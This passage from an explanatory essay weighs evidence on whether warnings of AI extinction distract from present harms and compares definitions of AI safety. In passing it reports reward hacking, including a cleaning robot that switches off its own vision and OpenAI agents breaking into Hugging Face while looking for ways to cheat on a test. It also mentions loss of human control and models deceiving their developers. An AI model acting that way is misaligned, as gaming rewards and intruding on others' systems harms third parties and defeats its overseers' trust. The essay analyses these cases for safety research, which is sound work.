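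They divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, and another about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

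Participants in Study 1 rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realised this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value, in brackets, is roughly the chance of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

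| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same | 1–10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same | 1–10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
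| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In Study 1, they also raised people's belief that it could cause immediate harm. That supports the rival account, but the same rise was smaller in Study 3 and could easily be due to chance.

Only one result fits the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. They may have come to care less about these harms, or a biased decision may have seemed minor compared with the end of humanity. Study 3 used a larger sample and found a slight rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between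 a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Study 2 was also the only study with British participants, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

The paper's title is a little stronger than this evidence. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was also careful to say that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

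Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about existential threats. But they rated the two about equal in impact, which is odd if an existential harm is a catastrophe for humanity. Many probably did not take the question about impact very literally, so it would be unwise to rely much on either the fall in Study 2 or the rise in Study 3.

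The experiments also leave out the most plausible way for distraction to happen, which is that a newspaper story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest. The control group read no headlines, so compared with that group, people who read about extinction didn't miss any other story. For this purpose, the fairer comparison is with the group that read about immediate harms. Participants also read the headlines only once, while real readers see such stories for years. Online volunteers' ratings also can't show how a foundation would divide its budget or which bill a committee would take up.

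When the study appeared, Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was also wrong about the coalitions that try to influence policy. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

### Searches, followers and grants

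In the spring of 2023, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the Statement on AI Risk brought existential risk a great deal of publicity. Late that year, Grunewald checked whether people and groups known for work on present harms had lost out, looking at what people did rather than what they said. He acknowledged that his own work is closer to the existential side of the dispute.

Google searches for critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, and for groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, were at least as common during and after the publicity about extinction risk as before it. The critics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump in followers around that time, perhaps because reporters writing about extinction went to them for the opposing view.

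Grunewald then tried to estimate cause and effect from searches since January 2022. He adjusted for general interest in AI, which could raise searches for extinction and for bias together. He measured changes in standard deviations, which reflect how much each kind of search usually varies. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. He could not distinguish most of the effects from zero.

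These estimates are right only if nothing apart from general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, and Grunewald admitted that something probably does. For example, a Senate hearing that covered both extinction and bias would increase searches for both without either causing the other. Copyright is also a poor measure, because many people who search for it are not thinking about AI. The model also implied that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, who is known for working on that risk. This implausible result suggests that the smaller effects are noise.

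There is less evidence about funding. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People, some apparently well after the spring. That November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over how many years. In October 2025 MacArthur, Ford and eight other foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme covering subjects such as work, education and democracy.

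So funding for work on present harms did not collapse. But ChatGPT had made every kind of AI work more fashionable, and the funding might have grown faster without talk of extinction. That talk might instead have persuaded these foundations to give more, and the totals can't show which happened.

Whether work on future risk takes money from work on present harms also depends on who funds it. Some groups that warn of extinction get money from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. If a donor would never have paid for an audit of face recognition, their funding of research on superintelligence takes no money from auditors. Competition seems more likely within a single budget, such as a government research council's, but there seems to be no published study of such a budget.

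### After Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation was closer to an experiment than the publicity of 2023, because hardly anyone expected it. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he had barely any online presence and was surprised by the size of the response. If talk of extinction strongly displaces news of present harms, coverage of those harms should have dropped in the weeks that followed.

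Nobody seems to have published a count that would show whether talk of future risk takes attention from present harms. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) describes massive coverage but doesn't measure it, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no figures for their "orders of magnitude" claim.

The dates count against one version of the complaint. The Hugging Face break-in became public almost eight weeks before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't be why newspapers paid it little attention that summer. AI as Normal Technology offers a simpler explanation. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction, by contrast, is easy to feel strongly about, and safety advocates were eager to talk to the press as soon as they had a newsworthy event. The public also learned that many executives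 think the danger is high and carry on regardless.

Coxon may even have brought the break-ins renewed attention. His resignation post, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, and news stories about his warning often described again what the agents had done. Reporters had reason to mention the break-ins because they made the warning more believable, but little reason to mention a wrongful arrest or a biased health-care score, which would not. If Coxon did distract anyone, it was probably from harms of that second kind.

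Coverage of product launches may displace more news of present harms than coverage of extinction risk does. In a June 2026 Straight Arrow News article, *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the media researcher Felix Simon said that reporters concentrate on big new models and underestimate the effects AI already has. Marisa Porto, who teaches at the University of North Carolina's journalism school, said that reporters rarely follow up to find out whether a product worked or what problems it caused.

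In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, responds to the charge that AI companies want newspapers to cover extinction so that there is less space for plagiarism and water use. He replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. This is a good answer to the charge of a plot, but it doesn't show that newspapers have room for both subjects, because a warning takes up the same space whether or not it is sincere.

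In late 2025, before the episode, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that 64% feared job losses and 52% feared misinformation. The least common fear, at 27%, was of an AI that goes rogue and destroys civilisation.

Within a week of the resignation, a Politico poll of 2,064 adults found much more alarm. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The two polls asked different questions, so they do not show that fear of extinction rose from 27% to 63%.

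People still worried about present harms, however. A few days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, that an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others, and that concern about jobs was still widespread. In the poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

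To detect distraction, a pollster would have to ask the same question about present harms before and after a scare, and Reuters and Ipsos came close to doing so. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 36% of Americans said in August that AI was having a negative impact on society, and 39% said so in a poll that ended on 20 September. The three-point change could be chance in a sample of about 1,300 people, and the question covered all of AI's effects together. But the question was about the present, and the answers give no sign that fear of the future had made people less concerned about AI's current effects.

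Worry about jobs had also been growing for some time. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

### Concern and salience

People who say they are worried about AI do not necessarily treat it as a priority. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that about half a percent of people tell Gallup that AI, or technology more generally, is the most important issue. They suspect that most of these people have something mundane in mind, such as a data centre near their home.

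Coxon does not seem to have changed this much. Shortly before the midterm elections in November, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well above AI among voters' concerns. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) describes a Gallup poll in which the leading issues were the economy, health care and the war with Iran.

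If so few voters rank AI as their top issue, talk of extinction can take very little of their attention away from biased software or lost jobs. Present harms from AI compete for that attention mostly with the price of food. They can still get attention in local politics. EconoTimes also mentions a poll in which 72% of people opposed having an AI data centre in their community.

Distraction is more likely where somebody has already set aside time or money for AI, such as a newspaper's technology desk, a foundation's AI programme or a legislative committee. Big Technology reported in September that politicians were using the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses. Hearings on extinction take a committee's time away from face recognition only if the committee would have met without the warnings. Grunewald's best evidence on this point was President Biden's executive order of October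 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs after months of talk about extinction, though one order can't show what usually happens.

Warnings of extinction also seem ineffective at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and children mobilised them most and existential risk least, in every demographic group. A forum post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran on 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act on them. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

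These results are hard to reconcile with the response to Coxon. Perhaps people are willing to read about extinction but don't want to act on it. Such stories could then take up space in the news without creating pressure to pass laws, which would be bad for both sides. Or perhaps a message in a survey affects people less than an insider who has given up his job.

### Studies that could settle it

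In a study published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White ran an experiment on real news with 48 mostly small American outlets. Groups of outlets agreed to run stories on a chosen subject, and the researchers picked at random which of two weeks the stories would appear in. Social media posts on the subject rose by about a fifth on the first day.

Researchers could repeat this with stories about extinction and count the outlets' other AI stories in the same weeks. If stories about wrongful arrests or dangerous chatbots became rarer, that would be direct evidence of distraction. Editors would have to be free to choose their other stories, because otherwise the extinction stories could not displace any of them.

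A cheaper study could use Coxon's resignation. Researchers would count stories about present harms for eight weeks before and after 8 September, using rules published in advance. They would then compare outlets that covered Coxon heavily with outlets that hardly mentioned him. This would be weaker evidence, because the two groups of outlets probably differ in other ways.

To test this on lawmakers, researchers could offer a briefing on extinction risk to a randomly chosen half of the members of several state legislatures, then compare the two halves' bills and hearings on present harms over two years. Members talk to one another, so some who weren't offered the briefing would hear about it anyway. Choosing whole committees at random would reduce this problem, but there are fewer committees than members, so a small effect would be easy to miss.

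A foundation could test the effect on funding during a real round of grant applications. Before scoring the applications, half of the reviewers would read a summary of the case for extinction risk, and the other half would read something unrelated. Each reviewer would then divide the same fixed budget. Buolamwini's fear would be justified, at least for that foundation, if the reviewers who had read about extinction gave less than the others to audits of face recognition, but not if they instead took the money from projects unrelated to AI.

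## What counts as a safety problem in a deployed system

A foundation that sets aside money for "AI safety" has to decide whether an audit of face recognition qualifies. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a research field affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. The audit falls outside the field if safety means preventing future systems from taking over. Defining safety as preventing harm would include both the audit and research on takeover.

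### Accidents

An influential definition comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The six of them worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic. They were concerned with accidents, which happen when someone designs a system for a certain task and it produces "harmful and unexpected results". Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligence, which they thought led to needlessly speculative arguments. They preferred problems that researchers could already study in experiments, and they explained five of them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

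- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback that it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
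- Distributional shift: the robot's habits are safe in an office but dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the system the wrong goal. Oversight is a problem when the designer knows the right goal but it isn't practical to check often whether the system is meeting it. Even with the right goal, a system that has learned from too little data or the wrong data can explore unsafely or fail in a new setting.

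These problems are harder to solve than they look. Penalising a robot for any change to the office, in order to prevent side effects, would also lead it to stop other people from changing anything. It works better to penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but this fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box and doing nothing would mean dropping it. Reward hacking has since caused trouble outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a test.

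Amodei and colleagues treated privacy, security and fairness as different kinds of problem from accidents, but they strongly supported work on all three.

### Three of the problems in real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a short paper first presented at a workshop in 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the five problems against real failures. Inioluwa Deborah Raji had worked on the second round of audits of face software, and Roel Dobbe studies the safety of AI systems.

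They took two car crashes as examples of unsafe exploration. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was coming, it could no longer avoid one, and Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. The human operator was supposed to step in, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds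 before it.

Raji and Dobbe stress that safeguards existed. Uber's managers could check afterwards whether operators had been paying attention, but they rarely did. The car, a Volvo, also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off and not fully replaced. Uber expected its experimental software to fail sometimes, so it had good reason to keep these safeguards working.

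Raji and Dobbe overstate the NTSB's finding, however, when they write that it named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to keep operators alert as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also called long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation, since people tend to stop watching a machine that usually works.

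The other crash, near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, killed Joshua Brown, who was using Autopilot in his Tesla. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must still pay attention. A truck turned across the road in front of Brown, neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way combined with Brown's inattention, and lists Tesla's design as a contributing factor because it let him stop paying attention for long periods.

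Brown could have taken control at any time, so Raji and Dobbe treat his ability to do so as another safeguard that existed but failed in use. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, was more critical of Tesla, and Automotive Fleet quotes him as saying that safeguards to keep drivers from using the system on certain roads "were lacking".

Tesla's rivals have had similar problems. The NTSB (2026) found that drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that killed three people. Both cars had BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, which monitors the driver. But the monitoring missed glances away from the road and could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone that blocked the view.

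Neither of the crashes Raji and Dobbe discuss is a clear example of unsafe exploration as Amodei and colleagues meant it. A system explores when it tries an action to find out what will happen, whereas these cars were following their normal routines. Raji and Dobbe mean that the companies were experimenting, by testing unfinished products on public roads and collecting data from them. This is a fair complaint, but it concerns the companies' conduct rather than how the software learned.

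Their example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from hundreds of thousands of customers, with the names removed, and offered $1 million for a better way to predict what people would like. Arvind Narayanan, who now co-writes AI as Normal Technology, and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could still identify some customers. Customers sued in 2009, and Netflix cancelled a second contest the next year.

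Netflix got better recommendations from the contest, but its customers lost privacy. They could sue because American law gives unusually strong protection to records of what people watch. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down if customers had been unable to sue. They note that worries about screen addiction, which carry less legal risk, had changed companies' decisions very little. They would also count harm done in building a system as a safety problem, such as badly paid work labelling disturbing images.

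Amodei and colleagues had considered harm to other people. They wrote that designers really want to avoid "negative externalities", the costs an action imposes on others, and that nobody needs to prevent a side effect everyone likes. But they were thinking of a designer who wants to avoid these costs and doesn't know how. At Netflix, by contrast, people decided to publish the data, and no learning system misbehaved.

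Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of scalable oversight with a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise doctors on cancer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years. Privacy laws kept patients' records out of reach, so Watson relied on official guidelines and published studies as a proxy for the experience of treating patients. Its advice was often too general to help. It was also slow to adapt. Regulators approved a new drug for tumours with a certain mutation after results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

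The MD Anderson cancer centre had dropped Watson by 2017, so the drug incident that Raji and Dobbe date to 2018 can't be the reason, though their account suggests it was. No doctor there ever trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients, so the known damage was to the centre's budget. The health-care software that used past spending to measure patients' need is a better example of a safety problem in a deployed system, because it affected which patients a hospital considered for extra care.

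In these four cases, someone who looked only at the goal, the training data and the algorithm would have missed much of what went wrong. Because the cases were chosen, they can't show how often AI systems fail for organisational reasons.

### Whose intentions matter

An invented example shows a problem with defining accidents by intention. A company gets applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally qualified, and it can interview 300 people. It trains a tool to predict which applicants its managers would choose. The managers have always favoured men, so the tool picks 200 men and 100 women. Without the bias it would have picked about 150 of each, so about 50 women have lost an interview. The tool works as designed, because it accurately predicts the managers' choices.

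Fifty women lose an interview whatever the designer knew or wanted, but whether this is an accident by Amodei and colleagues' definition depends on both. It is an accident if she wanted the best applicants and didn't know that the managers were biased, because she gave the tool the wrong goal and the harm was unexpected. It isn't an accident if she found the bias in testing and released the tool anyway, because she then expected the result, or if she wanted to favour men, because the tool did what she intended.

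Oddly, under this definition a problem stops being a safety problem if the company finds out about it and does nothing. A designer who knows about the bias and doesn't care has to be regulated, and a better algorithm won't help, so the distinction matters little to researchers, but it matters a great deal to anyone who records incidents or decides which products may be sold.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, made a similar objection to the first edition of the international safety report, which described bias and loss of control as malfunctions that could cause "unintended harm". He asked whose intentions the phrase referred to. It seemed to refer mainly to those of users, who can't be expected to spot a fault in a complicated product. Developers can foresee a kind of malfunction once it is well known, and Dobbe argues that they should be responsible for preventing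 it.

When a deployed system fails, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of the operator of Uber's self-driving car, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide, and a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines.

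Others still find intention useful. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that random noise may garble, so she adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message, which Bob recalculates to check for changes. But an eavesdropper can alter the message and calculate a matching checksum, so Alice needs a code based on a secret key to guard against deliberate changes. Because the two threats call for different tools, Lin and colleagues worry that using "safety" for both will dilute research and misdirect policy.

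Lin and colleagues count bias as a safety flaw, so they would include the hiring tool if its designer hadn't noticed the bias. But if the company wants to favour men, the harm is intended and nobody has attacked the software, so it is neither a safety failure nor a security failure. The same is true when a government uses accurate face recognition to persecute a minority.

### System safety

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants use an approach called system safety, which defines safety without reference to anybody's intentions. It starts from the losses that people want to prevent and covers everything that might lead to them, including managers, operators and regulators. It is sociotechnical, meaning that it treats a system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the work of the engineer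 Nancy Leveson to explain how the approach might apply to AI.

The central idea is a hazard, a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. A car driving itself while its driver isn't watching is in a hazardous state even if the road is empty. Engineers list these states and turn each into a constraint, such as a rule that the car must slow down and stop if the driver looks away for too long. They also decide who must enforce each constraint and keep checking that the constraint still works. By Dobbe's reasoning, Tesla would have to respond to the Williston crash by making sure its cars could detect a crossing truck or by restricting Autopilot to places where missing one could do no harm.

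Leveson argues that a person or program that controls a process needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of how the process works. Dobbe applies this to the Dutch authorities' false accusations of benefit fraud, which forced some families to sell their homes. The authorities' software had the power to act because it could trigger investigations of families. But it relied on information that the authorities had no right to use, took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguard against making one.

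System safety also distinguishes safety from reliability, which many people confuse. A reliable part does what its makers specified. Accurate face recognition is reliable, but if a government wants to use it to persecute people, it becomes more dangerous as it improves. An unreliable part can also be safe. Dobbe gives the example of weather forecasts in aviation, which are sometimes wrong, but pilots get new measurements during the flight and know how to deal with a sudden storm. He concludes that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it.

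Kroll and colleagues looked at past disasters for warning signs that also appear at AI companies. The most familiar include constant rush, pressure to grow and reluctance to hear bad news. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its stress test had shown that a rise in interest rates could hurt it badly. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

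One proposal is to protect critics inside a company from retaliation and give them real influence over decisions. Appointing someone to disagree isn't enough, because experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect on colleagues who know the dissent is just a procedure.

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical inventions, especially when these draw attention away from real systems, but the method doesn't require this. Leveson's main technique for finding hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to the possible loss of human control over AI systems, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to the most advanced models. The warning signs also fit OpenAI in 2026, when one team's observations about the company's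 agents did not reach the managers handling a related breakdown.

Evidence that STPA works for AI is still thin. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers spent five months working part-time on an STPA analysis of one of the company's services. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but the service was ordinary software, not AI. The loss-of-control study did not compare STPA with other methods. A long tradition of system safety doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Boeing, in an industry famous for that tradition, skipped checks on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed.

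Leveson also holds that "blame is the enemy of safety", because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. This seems to conflict with the argument, common among people who put present harms first, that naming a harm should show who is accountable for it. The United States deals with this conflict in road safety by separating investigation from liability. The NTSB looks for causes without assigning fault, the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, and courts decide who should pay. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot bent down to look for his phone and hit two people. Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 a judge upheld the verdict, which Tesla was expected to appeal. AI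 has no equivalent of the NTSB for incidents that don't involve vehicles, so journalists and lawyers do much of the investigating.

For the hiring tool, the hazard is that the software can reject qualified women without anyone noticing. The company could compare interview rates for men and women every month and give someone outside the hiring department the power to switch the tool off. Whether unfair rejection counts as a safety problem depends on whether it is on the list of losses, not on what the designer intended, and a company that wants to hire men will leave it out. This turns the dispute about whose intentions count into one about who writes the list. Dobbe concedes that system safety can strengthen existing power relations, and he wants those who need protection to have a say.

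### Three definitions of the field

Amodei and colleagues defined a kind of event. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead compare three answers to the question of which research belongs to the field of AI safety.

Proponents of the broadest definition of AI safety, called the Safety Conception, count research as part of the field if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment." These harms include bias, surveillance and lost jobs as well as terrorism and loss of control.

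Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is mainly or only about catastrophic harm from future systems. Some researchers define the field this way explicitly, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that others imply it when describing their work. In 2021, for instance, Hendrycks and his colleagues defined machine learning safety with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks".

On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and research counts as AI safety if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

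Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be best to have, without claiming that people actually follow the broad one. They judge each definition by whether it explains what existing research has in common and whether adopting it would reduce harm.

The argument from explanation starts from the variety of work that already counts as AI safety. One researcher writes software to detect unusual inputs, while another asks whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power. Both are trying to prevent harm from AI, and it is hard to think of anything else they have in common. The Catastrophic Conception fits this work badly because most technical research uses existing models and would be just as useful against smaller harms. For example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in the text they learned from. The Engineering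 Conception leaves out the researcher who asks about power, because engineers have no method for answering that question.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, found by a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a problem for almost any learning system. However, they had searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in research on noisy data. They also left out most work published only on forums or by companies, where extinction comes up more often. The review shows that a broad definition of safety fits a large body of research, though a narrower search would have returned a narrower range of work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that presenting safety as a matter of extinction may exclude researchers with other motives,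 mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the extinction risk against safety measures in general.

In their argument from harm reduction, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The first ranks projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent. The second focuses on catastrophe and gives low priority to work on present harms, however useful. The third, made up of engineers, does the same with work in philosophy and law. The second and third will therefore miss some of the best opportunities to reduce harm.

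Critics of a focus on catastrophe argue that it rewards people for how they describe their work. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, and only the team that linked its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting rules for the products they sell now.

Their case against the Engineering Conception is weaker if it means Leveson's kind of engineering. They worry that the conception would exclude proposals for governing AI, but system safety covers regulators and laws. They also say that traditional safety engineering has nothing comparable to harms from AI agents acting on their own, but other researchers have begun to apply STPA to such harms. Even Leveson's kind of engineering would still exclude the purely theoretical work.

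### The hiring tool under each definition

The table shows how each definition would classify the biased hiring tool. The last three rows show whether research on fixing the bias would count as AI safety.

| Definition | Designer unaware of the bias | Designer knew and released it anyway | Designer wanted the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (Amodei and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Unintended harm (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear | No |
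| System safety (Dobbe) | Yes, if unfair rejection is a listed loss | Same | Same |
| Preventing any harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preventing future catastrophe | No | No | No |
| Safety engineering | Only if it uses engineering methods | Same | Same |

Only the broadest definition always includes the hiring tool. The Engineering Conception would include a hazard analysis of the software, but it might exclude a lawyer's proposal to make employers publish their interview rates, even if the proposal helped more women. Under the Catastrophic Conception, research on the tool could count only if it taught people something about more dangerous systems. A method for detecting when software has learned the wrong goal might do that, but better hiring records would not.

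### Whether a broad field would lose its focus

People who fear catastrophe might object that work on preventing it would get less priority in a field that covers every harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, a field that ranks projects on merit will still put it first. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm, in which case they think it should not come first.

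The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the field can judge merit. A community that always picks the projects that prevent the most harm will, almost by definition, prevent more harm than one that ignores some of them, but this doesn't show that calling more things "safety" would create such a community. Reviewers would still have to compare an audit that gets 50 women an interview with research that might slightly lower the chance of a disaster, when experts' estimates of that chance differ widely.

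Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that exist. Some reviewers may therefore favour work on present harms, whatever its merits, because they can see the results. Others might always fund work on extinction because of the number of lives at stake. In practice, the choice of reviewers could matter more than the definition of a safety problem.

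A broad field could also lose expertise. Someone who investigates hiring software needs to know employment law and how companies recruit, while someone who tests whether a model is deceiving its developers needs to know how models work internally. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both kinds of researcher to publish in the same places and AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They find it plausible that this would produce new ideas about every kind of risk, but they offer no evidence. The studies showing how rarely the two communities work together don't test whether working together would help.

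Medicine is a broad field that includes narrow specialities such as oncology. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes a similar approach to AI. It calls its subject "existential safety", acknowledges that it neglects many other safety and social issues, and does not argue that its subject should come first. It also observes that most work relevant to existential safety is relevant to smaller problems too.

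Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. Their reasons are stronger against letting one group claim the word "safety" for itself than against letting researchers specialise. A specialist in existential safety can still read research on bias, and a funder can support both. Using "AI safety" for the prevention of any harm, and more exact names for its parts, would not satisfy them, but it would give them most of what they want without asking every researcher to be a generalist.

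### Questions of power and legitimacy

Even the broadest of the three definitions leaves some questions out. Suppose the company corrects its hiring tool so that it picks 150 men and 150 women. A rejected applicant may still want to know why software judged her at all, who decided that it should, and how she can challenge the result. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm. They also exclude from safety any work that values openness for its own sake or mainly seeks justice for people AI has already harmed.

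They do this partly to show that their definition isn't so broad that it's meaningless. But the definition excludes much of what people who put present harms first want. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors complained in 2023 that power was becoming concentrated among a few people, and Joy Buolamwini wants redress for people whom AI systems have harmed. Researchers could count work on bias and surveillance as AI safety and still not address those demands.

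The boundary isn't very clear either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the private concentration of power clearly belongs to AI safety, presumably because it can hurt people, but they exclude questions about power in general. Raji and Dobbe would include more, because they want affected communities to have meaningful ways to object before anyone decides what "safe" requires.

The broadest definition of AI safety includes research on preventing the bias against the 50 women from recurring next year. Research on how to compensate them for the interviews they lost this year is mainly about justice, and would count as safety only if it also aimed to make employers more careful.

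## How laws and company policies divide the two kinds of harm

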